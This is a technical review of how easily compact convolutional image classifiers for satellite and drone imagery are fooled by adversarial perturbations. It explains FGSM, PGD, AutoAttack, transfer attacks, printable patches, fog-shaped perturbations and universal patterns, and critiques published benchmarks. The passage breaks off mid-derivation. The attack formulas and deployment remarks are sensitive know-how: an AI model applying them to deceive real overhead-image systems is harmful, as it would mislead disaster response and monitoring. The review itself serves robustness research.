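# Adversarial robustness of lightweight convolutional classifiers in satellite and aerial imagery

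## Compact networks, overhead images and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. This report covers convolutional neural networks that classify images. These networks pass an image through layers of small filters and learn the numbers in those filters (the weights, or parameters) from labelled examples. A compact network is built or compressed to run on little memory and power, and usually has under about 10 million parameters. Networks this small can run aboard the satellites, aircraft and drones that capture overhead imagery (pictures of the ground taken from above).

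The most common task is scene classification, in which a network gives one label, such as "airport" or "forest", to a whole image tile. In *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Huang and Hu (2026) distinguish it from object detection, where the network must also draw a box around each object. They list urban planning, damage assessment after disasters and environmental monitoring among scene classification's uses.

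In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an ordinary photograph. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) studied the same problem in visible-light satellite images, as far as they knew for the first time. Whether a network small enough to run on a drone is easier to fool than a large one is a separate question that is harder to answer than it seems.

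### Why the networks are small

A satellite in low orbit can exchange data with a ground station only during short passes. In *Onboard Satellite Image Classification for Earth Observation*, Le, Ha and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to analyse images on board, and they say most on-board networks are small because power is limited and processors are slow. The European Φ-Sat-1 mission, for instance, carried a small convolutional cloud detector.

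Drones have a similar problem. According to *TakuNet* (Rossi, Filippini and colleagues, 2026), an on-board vision system typically has 4 to 15 watts available, and radio links often cannot carry a steady stream of images over long distances. Sending images to a server is least dependable in a disaster, when the network may be down and the images matter most.

Le and colleagues preferred EfficientViT-M2, a compact network of about 4 million parameters that combines convolution with transformer attention layers. It reached 98.76% accuracy in their tests. But most research on attacks concerns a handful of older convolutional networks originally designed for mobile phones.

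*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) built a compact network from blocks that expand the data to six times as many channels, filter each channel, and then reduce the number of channels again. A channel is one layer of an image or of a network's intermediate result, such as the red values of a photograph. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) refined the design with an automated search that measured speed on a phone. In *ShuffleNet V2* (2018), each block leaves half the channels unchanged, filters the other half, then shuffles the two halves together so that information can pass between them. The parameter counts for its versions come from the software library PyTorch, whose reference page for the standard version, *torchvision.models.shufflenet v2 x1 0*, lists 2,278,604.

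Networks designed for drone images can be far smaller. Rossi and colleagues' TakuNetV2 has 45,704 parameters and takes up 0.18 megabytes. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, it processed 101.5 images a second at 8 watts. *VeloxNet* (Ferdaus, Ioup and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 399,366 parameters for the same kind of work.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (millions) | Labels | Source |
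|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 | 300 | 1,000 | Sandler and colleagues |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.4 | 219 | 1,000 | *Searching for MobileNetV3* |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.5 | 56 | 1,000 | *Searching for MobileNetV3* |
| ShuffleNetV2 0.5× | 1.4 | 41 | 1,000 | PyTorch; *ShuffleNet V2* |
| ShuffleNetV2 1.0× | 2.3 | 146 | 1,000 | PyTorch; *ShuffleNet V2* |
| ShuffleNetV2 1.5× | 3.5 | 299 | 1,000 | PyTorch; *ShuffleNet V2* |
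| VeloxNet | 0.40 | 461 | 5 | Ferdaus and colleagues |
| TakuNetV2 | 0.046 | 45 | 4 | Rossi and colleagues |

For comparison, ResNet-50, the larger network on which researchers have tested many defences, has about 23.5 million parameters.

A lower parameter count in the table does not always mean less computation. VeloxNet has about an eighth of MobileNetV2's parameters but needs more operations. The number of labels also has a large effect on the parameter count of networks this small. MobileNetV2 ends with 1,280 features, so a final layer for 1,000 labels has 1.28 million weights, while one for five labels has 6,400. This is why the five-label MobileNetV2 that Ferdaus and colleagues trained on aerial images has only 2,230,277 parameters.

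Training matters at least as much as design. Ferdaus and colleagues and Rossi and colleagues both tested that same five-label MobileNetV2 on AIDER, a set of 6,433 aerial disaster images. Before any attack, the first team reports an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 72.9%, and the second reports 93.0%. Ferdaus and colleagues trained every network with one recipe, while Rossi and colleagues kept each network's published recipe. The two teams also divided the images differently. The twenty-point gap between their scores is larger than most of the differences between architectures, so numbers from different papers are a poor basis for ranking designs.

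### Depthwise-separable convolution

Most of these designs save their parameters in the same way. An ordinary convolutional layer does two jobs at once: it looks for patterns across neighbouring pixels, and it combines the input channels into new ones. Each output channel needs its own small filter for every input channel. With filters K pixels wide, M input channels and N output channels, the layer has

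K² × M × N weights.

Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, made a separable form of this layer the basis of their network. A depthwise step first filters each channel alone, with one K×K filter apiece. A pointwise step then mixes the channels at each pixel, without looking at the neighbours. The two steps together need

K² × M + M × N weights.

A layer in their network with 3×3 filters, 128 input channels and 128 output channels has 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights in ordinary form. In separable form, the depthwise step has 9 × 128 = 1,152 weights and the pointwise step has 128 × 128 = 16,384, for a total of 17,536, or 8.4 times fewer. The general ratio of separable to ordinary weights is 1/N + 1/K², where N is the number of output channels and K is the filter width. As N grows, the ratio approaches 1/K², so the reduction for a 3×3 layer can never exceed a factor of nine.

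Computation falls in the same proportion, because the layer applies every weight at every position. On this layer's 56×56 grid, the number of multiplications drops from about 462 million to 55 million.

Howard and colleagues trained two versions of the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one with ordinary convolutions and one with separable convolutions. The separable version cut the parameters from 29.3 million to 4.2 million, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.7% to 70.6%. The pointwise steps account for almost 95% of the remaining computation, which is why later designs such as TakuNetV2 split those into groups as well.

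Designers can also shrink a network after training. Structured pruning removes whole channels, and quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, commonly 8 instead of 32. Both change the function the network computes, so a robustness figure measured before compression may not hold afterwards.

### How overhead images differ from photographs

Unlike an ordinary photograph, a tile seen from straight above has no top or bottom, so it is an equally valid picture of the same place after a 90-degree turn. A classifier must therefore give it the same label at every rotation, and anyone who places a misleading pattern on the ground must account for every rotation too.

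The objects are also small. Rossi and colleagues report satellite pixel sizes from under a metre to tens of metres, so a car may cover a few pixels or be lost within one. The overhead view hides the car's side, which a network trained on street photographs would use to recognise it. Huang and Hu add that a scene often contains many objects scattered over a cluttered background, whereas an ordinary photograph tends to have one subject in the middle.

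Many satellite sensors record more than red, green and blue. Near-infrared light, for example, carries information about vegetation health. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from radar echoes instead of light, and these echoes pass through cloud. Adding bands to a network's input gives an attacker who can reach the image data more values to alter.

Finally, labelled overhead images are scarce. Some collections have only a few thousand, whereas ImageNet has more than a million labelled photographs. Researchers usually fine-tune a network trained on ImageNet, but Rossi and colleagues note that what a network learns from ground-level pictures transfers poorly to overhead images.

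Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- AID: 10,000 aerial images of 600×600 pixels in 30 scene classes.
- EuroSAT: 27,000 tiles of 64×64 pixels from the Sentinel-2 satellites, with 13 spectral bands and 10 classes of land use and land cover.
- UC Merced: 2,100 aerial images of 256×256 pixels in 21 classes, or 100 images per class. Huang and Hu consider it too small for training deep networks.
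- AIDERV2: 16,723 aerial images in four classes (earthquake, flood, fire and normal).
- DOTA: large aerial images in which boxes mark objects such as ships and vehicles. It serves to test detectors, which researchers score by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area.

### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an input to cause a model to err. If a classifier f correctly labels an image x as y, the attacker looks for an altered image x* close to x such that f(x*) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, x* must receive a particular wrong label, such as "forest" for an image of an airport.

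Most studies limit how much an adversarial image can differ from the original by setting a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. They write ε as a fraction of 255 because each colour channel usually has 256 levels. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight levels, which is hard to see.

The meaning of a perturbation budget can depend on whether code applies it before or after normalizing the image. For the standard ShuffleNetV2, PyTorch rescales pixel values to between 0 and 1, then normalizes them by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.23. Code that adds 8/255 after this normalization changes the original pixel values by less than two levels on the 0–255 scale. Two papers can therefore report the same ε for attacks of quite different strength.

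Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack and budget, and readers need both details to interpret the figure. Some papers instead report an attack's success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that the attack flips. If clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 45%, the success rate is 50%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, since a better attack may lower it.

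The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output is. FGSM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, write it as

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

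The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the attack then changes every value by the full budget. The attack requires one gradient calculation.

A linear example shows why so small a change can do so much. Suppose a classifier computed its score for "airport" by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the attacker moves each by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 8/255, that is

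(8/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

No pixel has visibly changed, but if the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in a simple two-way classifier, a fall of 4.7 divides the odds by about 110. This lowers the classifier's confidence in its answer from 95% to about 15%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because when each value moves up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel. With equal-sized weights, the typical shift is about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift. Good results on noisy images, such as those Le and colleagues report for their preferred network, are therefore weak evidence that a network can resist a deliberate attack.

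The sum depends on how many inputs there are and how large the weights are. The number of parameters does not enter into it, so a compact network gets no protection from being small, and nothing in the arithmetic says that it must be more fragile either. More inputs do add up to more leverage: at the same weights, a EuroSAT tile with all 13 bands would allow a shift of about 1.7, against 0.4 with three. (Training would not normally leave the weights the same, so this is a reason for suspicion about extra bands and no more than that.)

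Real networks are not linear, and the direction that raises the loss changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and computing a new gradient at each:

x*ₜ₊₁ = clip( x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x*ₜ, y)) ).

If a value differs from the original by more than ε, the clip operation moves it back to the edge of the budget. The first step starts from x or, in the usual form of PGD, from a random point within the budget. A label such as PGD-10 means ten steps. PGD is also used to generate images for adversarial training, a defence in which a network learns from images perturbed to fool it, with new perturbations generated as it trains.

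PGD can fail even when a network is easy to fool. Some defences cause this through gradient masking, which makes the network's gradients useless for guiding an attack without making the network any harder to fool. A badly chosen step size can have a similar result. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks meant to catch such cases. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses no gradients and instead tries random changes to square regions of the image, keeping those that help the attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Because the settings are fixed, researchers cannot accidentally weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

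Even AutoAttack is not tailored to the defence it is used against. An adaptive attack, which is designed with a specific defence in mind, is a harder test for a system that cleans its input or checks it for tampering.

### Who the attacker is and what they can reach

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning they require full knowledge of the model's weights, which they use to compute the gradient. They test a model under conditions close to the worst case, so they are the right test for a claim of robustness, but they may overstate what an attacker without access to the weights could do.

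Mei and colleagues describe two main options for an attacker who does not have the weights. The attacker can query the target repeatedly and estimate the gradient from its outputs, or can mount a transfer attack by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the target. Few outsiders will be able to query a network in orbit, so transfer is probably the more realistic threat there. Transfer works better when the substitute closely resembles the target, so operators who start from public weights may make the attack easier. For example, an operator might have fine-tuned ShuffleNetV2 weights for a satellite, and anyone can download the original weights to build a substitute.

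Attacks also differ in whether they alter the image file or the scene on the ground. Altering the file means changing pixel values after the camera has recorded them. This suits FGSM and PGD, which need exact control over every pixel value, but the attacker must reach the data before the network processes them. If a satellite or drone classifies images on board, the attacker must get into its software or memory. If the images are first sent to a server, the attacker can also target the transmission link and the storage.

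An attacker on the ground needs no such access, and has a much harder technical problem. Mei and colleagues point out that faint changes spread over a whole image do not survive the passage through a real camera. The usual answer is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region, which can be printed and placed in the scene. In their notation

x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p,

where p is the patch, M is a mask equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the images value by value. Inside the mask the attacker may use any colour, so ε no longer applies and the limit is one of area. A network trained to resist changes of 8/255 has had no training against this. Designers of patches often add terms to the loss that favour smooth patterns and printable colours, and sometimes camouflage.

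Czaja and colleagues (2018) described several difficulties specific to overhead images. Haze, cloud and the angle of the sun alter the colours that reach the sensor. The scene can also change in the days between satellite passes, so a field may be green in one image and bare in the next. With sensors that record many bands, the attacker can produce only combinations of values that some real material reflects. They proposed designing a single patch against a series of images of the same place, summing the loss over all the images and scaling the patch to each image's pixel size. They tested this by pasting patches into image files, not by placing physical patches on the ground.

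Pixel size probably determines whether a physical attack is practical. A patch of 20×20 pixels covers less than 1% of a 224×224 tile. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the patch would be six metres across and fit on a roof. At 10 metres per pixel, the resolution of Sentinel-2's sharpest bands, it would be 200 metres across and cover four hectares. Experiments on EuroSAT, which uses Sentinel-2 images, are therefore mostly evidence about attackers who can alter the image file, whereas drone and high-resolution aerial images are open to both physical and digital attacks.

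## Benchmark comparisons of compact and large classifiers

In 2023, Mei and colleagues trained 23 classifiers on the same overhead images and ran the same attacks on all of them, which is the most direct way to test whether compact networks are easier to fool. Their study still seems to be the broadest comparison on overhead images that includes compact networks.

Seven of the 23 networks are compact: MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3-Small, MobileNetV3-Large, and ShuffleNetV2 at four widths (0.5×, 1.0×, 1.5× and 2.0×). Their standard versions, which have a final layer for 1,000 labels, have 1.4 to 7.4 million parameters. Another twelve are larger convolutional networks, from DenseNet-121 at 8 million parameters to WRN-101-2 at 127 million. They include five ResNets and two designs based on ResNet. ResNeXt splits the filters into parallel groups, and Wide ResNet (WRN) has more channels per layer.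 In the three DenseNets, each layer receives the output of every earlier layer in its block. The last four networks, two ViTs and two Swins, are transformers, which cut an image into squares and learn how the squares relate.

Mei and colleagues trained on half of the AID images and tested on the other half, so each accuracy was measured on 5,000 images. None of the classifiers was hardened against adversarial attacks.

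### The attacks

The benchmark uses FGSM at three strengths, PGD with ten steps, AutoAttack and two further attacks, MI-FGSM and C&W.

MI-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, as PGD does, but keeps a running total of the gradients it has seen:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(x*ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x*ₜ, y)‖₁.

Each step then moves the image by α · sign(gₜ₊₁) and clips the result to the perturbation budget. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total is kept, and the division puts every new gradient on the same scale. Directions that recur across steps build up in the total, while any that appear only once soon fade. Recurring directions tend to be less specific to the network under attack, which is why momentum helps a perturbation work on other networks.

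C&W takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who published it in 2017. It has no fixed budget in its usual form. It searches for the smallest change δ that flips the label, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ),

where h is positive as long as the correct label has the highest score and falls to zero once another label overtakes it. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. Because the search favours the smallest change that works, the altered image usually ends up only just across the network's decision boundary. A second network, with its boundary in a slightly different place, may still label that image correctly.

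Mei and colleagues call the three FGSM strengths small, middle and large, and give no ε values when describing the benchmark or its results. Readers can therefore compare networks within the study, but can't compare its figures with another paper's result at 8/255.

### How to read the results grid

For each attack, the accuracies form a 23 × 23 grid. One axis lists the networks on which Mei and colleagues computed the perturbations, and the other lists the networks that classified the perturbed images. The 23 cells on the diagonal are white-box results, because the two networks are the same. The other 506 cells are transfer results.

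A network appears in the grid both as a target and as a source of perturbations. As a target, ShuffleNetV2 1.0× has one white-box accuracy and 22 accuracies against perturbations generated on other networks. As a source, it has 22 cells that show how useful it would be to an attacker as a substitute for another network. A network that makes a poor substitute may still be easy to attack.

The cells report raw accuracy, so images that a network misclassified before any attack also count as errors. Where an attack has little effect, a cell mostly reflects the target's clean accuracy. In their separate tests on object detectors, Mei and colleagues avoided this by setting each detector's score on clean images to 100%.

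### White-box results

Under the small FGSM attack, most of the 23 classifiers stayed above 50% accuracy. With larger perturbations, most fell below 30%. Under AutoAttack, no network reached 0.05%, so each classified at most two of the 5,000 images correctly.

Mei and colleagues also list the five most accurate networks under each attack. The table below sorts them by type, with parameter counts in millions for the standard 1,000-label versions. (On this basis ResNet-50 has 25.6 million; the lower figure of 23.5 million leaves out the final layer.)

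| White-box test | Compact networks in the top five | Other networks in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | ResNet-152 (60), DenseNet-169 (14), Swin-T (28), WRN-50-2 (69), Swin-S (50) |
| FGSM, small | none | ViT-B/16 (87), ViT-B/32 (88), Swin-S (50), Swin-T (28), WRN-101-2 (127) |
| FGSM, middle | none | ResNeXt-50 (25), ResNeXt-101 (89), ResNet-152 (60), WRN-101-2 (127), WRN-50-2 (69) |
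| FGSM, large | none | ResNeXt-50 (25), ResNeXt-101 (89), ResNet-152 (60), WRN-101-2 (127), ResNet-50 (26) |
| C&W | none | ViT-B/32 (88), ViT-B/16 (87), ResNeXt-50 (25), ResNet-152 (60), WRN-101-2 (127) |
| PGD, ten steps | ShuffleNetV2 2.0× (7.4), second; MobileNetV3-Large (5.4), fifth | ResNeXt-50 (25), DenseNet-121 (8), DenseNet-169 (14) |
| MI-FGSM | ShuffleNetV2 2.0× (7.4), third; MobileNetV3-Large (5.4), fifth | ResNeXt-50 (25), DenseNet-121 (8), DenseNet-169 (14) |
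| AutoAttack | no network above 0.05% | no network above 0.05% |

Mei and colleagues conclude from these results that compact networks are easier to fool in white-box settings, but also that model size has no effect on white-box attacks. These conclusions seem contradictory, though they could both be true if the first refers to differences between model families and the second to differences within a family, such as between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152.

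Under PGD, ShuffleNetV2 2.0× ranked second, ahead of every ResNet, every Wide ResNet and all four transformers, and MobileNetV3-Large ranked fifth. The five best networks under PGD average 12 million parameters, while the five best under middle-strength FGSM average 74 million. Only ResNeXt-50 is in both groups. These results could therefore be cited as evidence that small networks are either more or less robust than large ones, depending on the attack chosen.

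The AutoAttack results help to interpret the PGD ranks. Mei and colleagues used the same experimental settings for all their attacks, presumably including the same perturbation budget for PGD and AutoAttack. If so, AutoAttack found a perturbation within the budget that caused an error on almost every image that a network still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD. Second place for ShuffleNetV2 2.0× therefore means that PGD made slower progress on it than on most other networks, perhaps only because the step size suited it badly. That would give some protection against an attacker limited to ten steps, but anyone who has the weights can run a hundred.

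The ranks could also be unreliable because of sampling error. If the accuracies under PGD were around 1%, two networks would have to differ by about 0.4 percentage points for a test on 5,000 images to distinguish them with any confidence, and that figure leaves out variation between training runs.

The same check weakens two of the study's other white-box conclusions. Mei and colleagues describe transformers as more resilient than convolutional networks, but transformers reach the top five only under small FGSM and C&W, which are among the gentler tests, and not under PGD or MI-FGSM. They also call MI-FGSM the most effective attack in both white-box and transfer settings. That can't be right as a general white-box ranking, since MI-FGSM left at least five networks with measurable accuracy and AutoAttack left none.

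There is still some support for the claim about compact networks. Under C&W and FGSM with small perturbations, most accuracies are well above zero, so differences between networks are more likely to be real, and no compact network ranks in the top five. But these tests only measure robustness to a weak attacker. All 23 networks failed against a strong attacker with access to the weights, and it made no practical difference whether they had 1.4 million parameters or 127 million.

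Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. AID has separate classes for sparse, medium and dense residential areas, and a network that confuses two of these loses as much accuracy as one that mistakes an airport for a forest. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, found that the wrong labels were generally concentrated in classes whose features resembled those of the correct class. An untargeted attack may therefore reduce a network's usefulness less than its accuracy. This does not apply to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label.

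### Natural noise

Mei and colleagues tested the same 23 classifiers on seven kinds of natural disturbance: Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper and random noise, plus simulated rain, snow and fog. They applied each at five intensities, producing 35 altered versions of the test images.

Random noise degraded performance the most. Compact networks were slightly less robust than the other convolutional networks, and transformers were more robust than both. Within most families, the larger versions were more robust. DenseNet and Swin were exceptions, which Mei and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting.

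MobileNetV3-Large is the only compact network to rank among the five best, which it does under Poisson noise, fog and snow. This is a reason to choose it when a hazy region calls for a small network, but it is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. ViT-B/16, for example, was among the five best under Gaussian noise but not under PGD.

### Transfer between networks

The off-diagonal cells cover attacks made without access to the target's weights, and the networks resisted these much better. FGSM and C&W perturbations had almost no effect on networks other than the one they were computed on. MI-FGSM transferred best, followed by AutoAttack. Perturbations transferred well between versions of the same design. For example, those computed on ResNet-50 also worked well on ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers was poor in both directions.

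Perturbations computed on compact networks fooled other networks less often than perturbations computed on large ones. This does not show that compact networks are safer to deploy, because an attacker who wants to fool a ShuffleNetV2 can compute the perturbations on a substitute that is also a ShuffleNetV2.

The choice of networks may account for part of the difference. Of the 22 other networks available for testing a ResNet-50 perturbation, eight are closely related to ResNet-50 (four ResNets, two ResNeXts and two Wide ResNets). ShuffleNetV2 1.0× has three close relatives in the set, and MobileNetV2 has two. If perturbations transfer best between networks of similar design, ResNet-50 will look like a better source on average even if its perturbations transfer no better to unrelated networks. A fairer comparison would exclude related networks or count them separately.

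Larger networks in a family better resisted perturbations crafted on other networks. This would matter for small hardware, because it suggests that the smallest version of a design is the most vulnerable. However, accuracy under attack exaggerates the difference because it also depends on clean accuracy. If a small network has 90% clean accuracy and its larger sibling has 95%, a perturbation that makes each misclassify 10% of the images it had classified correctly lowers their accuracies to 81% and 85.5%. The larger network then appears 4.5 points more robust, even though the attack succeeded equally often on both. Comparing attack success rates on the images each network originally classified correctly would remove this problem.

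Mei and colleagues also report that the most robust member of a family was usually the second largest, and again suggest overfitting as the reason. Only the ResNets, the DenseNets, the ShuffleNets and, more loosely, the MobileNets are useful for testing this pattern. ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and Swin have only two members each, so the second largest is also the smallest, and if it were the most robust, that would count against the idea that bigger is better. The two ViTs have nearly the same number of parameters and differ mainly in patch size. A pattern based on four families, with no obvious mechanism behind it, is a weak reason to choose ShuffleNetV2 1.5× over 2.0×.

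### Stronger transfer attacks since 2025

The 2023 transfer results came from C&W and FGSM, general-purpose attacks that were not designed to transfer. Later work on overhead images has concentrated on attacks that are designed to do so.

*Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a perturbation can overfit its source model, much as a network can overfit its training data. To reduce this overfitting, the attack varies the image while computing the perturbation. At each step it rotates, scales or crops a batch of images, picks random rectangles, and blends the contents of each rectangle with the same region of another image. It repeats this several times and computes the gradient from all the mixed images together. Blending only part of the image leaves the rest of the scene intact, so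 the gradient still relates to the object the attacker wants to disguise.

Liu and colleagues also replace cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which first converts a network's raw scores into probabilities. They argue that its gradient fades as the attack proceeds, so their attack lowers the raw score of the correct class directly. The substitution makes sense, although in an untargeted attack the gradient should be weakest at the start. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. Early in the attack, while p is still close to 1, the derivative is close to zero, and it grows in magnitude as the attack succeeds. With the raw score as the loss, the corresponding derivative has the same size throughout.

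A third term smooths the perturbation with an averaging filter, because very fine patterns tend to be specific to one network.

Liu and colleagues tested their attack on ship images from FGSCR-42 and aircraft images from MTARSI, using six source networks, and compared it with 12 earlier attacks. With a ResNet as the source on MTARSI, it raised the success rate against unseen networks by 17.28% on average. Because this figure is averaged over the target networks, it does not show whether compact networks fared better or worse than large ones. The increase means that the low transfer rates of 2023 were partly due to the limitations of the attacks, so an operator should not rely on them.

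### Perturbations that look like fog

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents FogFool, an attack that adds visible fog that a viewer would take for weather. It adjusts the fog's shape until the network misclassifies the image.

The fog begins as Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics. The program lays a grid over the image, assigns a random direction to each grid point and interpolates smoothly between them, which gives soft, irregular blobs. It adds six such layers together. Each layer has twice the spatial frequency of the one before and half the amplitude, so the coarsest layer contributes about half of the total. If C is the resulting fog pattern and x the clean image, the attack computes

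F = (1 − λ_w) · C + λ_w

x* = λ_b · F + (1 − λ_b) · x,

where λ_w controls how white the fog is and λ_b controls how thickly it covers the scene. The attack then uses the network's gradient to reshape C, smoothing the pattern as it goes.

FogFool made classifiers output a chosen wrong label for 97.67% of images from UC Merced and 99.93% from NWPU, a dataset with 45 scene classes. Against networks whose weights the attack had not used, its success rate reached 83.74% on NWPU. It also withstood JPEG compression and filtering better than earlier attacks. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the last two results to the coarse scale of the fog, because different networks rely on many of the same large structures in a scene and compression mainly discards fine detail.

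These rates are not directly comparable with results for PGD at a fixed ε. With λ_b at 0.2, white fog raises a pixel from level 55 to level 95, a change five times larger than a budget of 8/255 allows. Some of the errors may also occur because the fog hides the ground. Thick fog with no adversarial design would cause mistakes too, so FogFool's transfer rates are most informative when compared with the error rate under ordinary simulated fog of the same density. This matters less for the targeted results, because plain fog would rarely cause a classifier to assign a harbour image to the one wrong class, out of 44, that an attacker had chosen.

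Although this attack is called "physical", the attacker still has to alter the image file, because nobody can arrange real fog over a town in a pattern computed from a gradient. The fog disguises the change, since an analyst who looks at the image sees a hazy day. It is still an open question whether compact networks that tolerate natural fog, such as MobileNetV3-Large in the 2023 benchmark, also resist fog designed against them.

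### Universal perturbations

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ, within the budget, that makes a network misclassify most images when added to them.

In a linear classifier, one pattern would work on thousands of different scenes because the change that lowers the "airport" score fastest depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every airport. Real networks are not linear, so a universal perturbation is usually weaker than one made for a particular image at the same ε.

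This attack is convenient because the attacker computes the pattern once, on the ground, with as much computing power as they like. For a 224×224 colour image, the pattern takes up about 150 kilobytes at one byte per value, and applying it requires one addition per pixel value. Malicious code on a drone could add the pattern to every frame, even on a processor far too slow to run PGD in flight.

Mei and colleagues review several universal attacks on overhead images. One of them, FBUA, produces a single pattern for synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images that fools many architectures on a large share of targets, without access to the network it attacks.

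Some authors use "universal" in another sense, to mean that an adversarial image fools many networks. The *UAE-RS dataset* (Xu and Ghamisi, 2024) contains images of this kind, each with its own perturbation. They were made with Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack, which need no knowledge of the target network. Because the images are public, anyone with a compact classifier can measure its accuracy on them without writing an attack. Low accuracy proves that the classifier is vulnerable, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence that it is robust, because a real attacker is not limited to these images.

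### Newer benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have added little about compact networks applied to overhead images. *Beyond ImageNet* (2025) compares eleven compact designs, including versions of MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet with around 2 to 3 million parameters. It uses "robustness" to mean maintaining accuracy across datasets, not resisting attacks.

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) compares the adversarial robustness of a MobileNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet fine-tuned on several datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. It reports a minimum and a maximum accuracy under attack for each network. Depending on the dataset and the attack, the minimum ranged from 3.49% to 90.13% for MobileNet, from 6.53% to 65.09% for ResNet-50, and from 4.79% to 33.24% for DenseNet.

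MobileNet thus has both the lowest and the highest of these minimums. The evaluation concludes that ResNet-50 and MobileNet are robust across different data and attacks, but a spread of almost 87 points within one network suggests that the data and the attack matter far more than the choice of network. An undefended network that keeps 90% accuracy probably faced a weak attack or a very small perturbation budget. Because the ranges pool all the datasets, they can't be used to predict how MobileNet would perform on satellite tiles.

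Research on overhead images has meanwhile moved toward much larger models. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compute perturbations on several image encoders at once and use them to attack vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Combining encoders this way should also strengthen attacks on compact classifiers, but they did not study this. In a survey from March 2026, Huang and Hu still list robust scene classification as an open problem and call for evaluation methods suited to overhead images.

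### Why a comparison of finished networks does not reveal a cause

In 2019, Chen and colleagues found that networks with different structures, trained on the same overhead images, differed in vulnerability. They concluded that extracting features at several scales makes a network harder to attack. InceptionV1, one of the designs they describe, does this by running filters of different sizes side by side. But it also has far fewer parameters than ResNet-50, fewer layers, and none of the shortcut connections that define a ResNet. Any of these features, or several together, could have produced the difference in vulnerability.

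Mei and colleagues' benchmark includes more networks but has the same difficulty, because the networks differ in more than size. MobileNetV3-Large and ResNeXt-50 differ in parameter count, convolution type, activation functions and design method. Even MobileNetV3-Small and MobileNetV3-Large differ in their layers as well as their size.

ShuffleNetV2 2.0× and DenseNet-121 are the closest to a matched pair in the top five. They have 7.4 million and 8 million parameters, and they ranked second and third under PGD and swapped places under MI-FGSM. ShuffleNetV2 uses depthwise convolutions, whereas DenseNet-121 uses ordinary ones. Their similar rankings are only weak evidence that the type of convolution matters less than the size of the network, because DenseNet-121 also does several times as much computation per image and both networks had almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack. Testing this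 would require changing the width, layers or training of a single network while holding the rest fixed, then attacking it again, rather than comparing more existing networks.

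## Controlled experiments on size, layer type and training

Few controlled experiments have tested how size, layer type or training affects the robustness of compact networks on overhead images. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs, either ImageNet or CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel images in ten classes), and some from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only two of the studies in this section used overhead images, and neither varied the size of a compact network while holding everything else fixed. But the mathematics of small perturbations is the same for any kind of image, and it limits the possible reasons why one network is easier to fool than another.

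### Margins and gradients

A classifier scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score. The margin m is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so a positive margin means the classifier is correct.

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε and wants to raise the loss L. If the changes δᵢ are small enough for the loss to behave almost linearly, then

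L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ.

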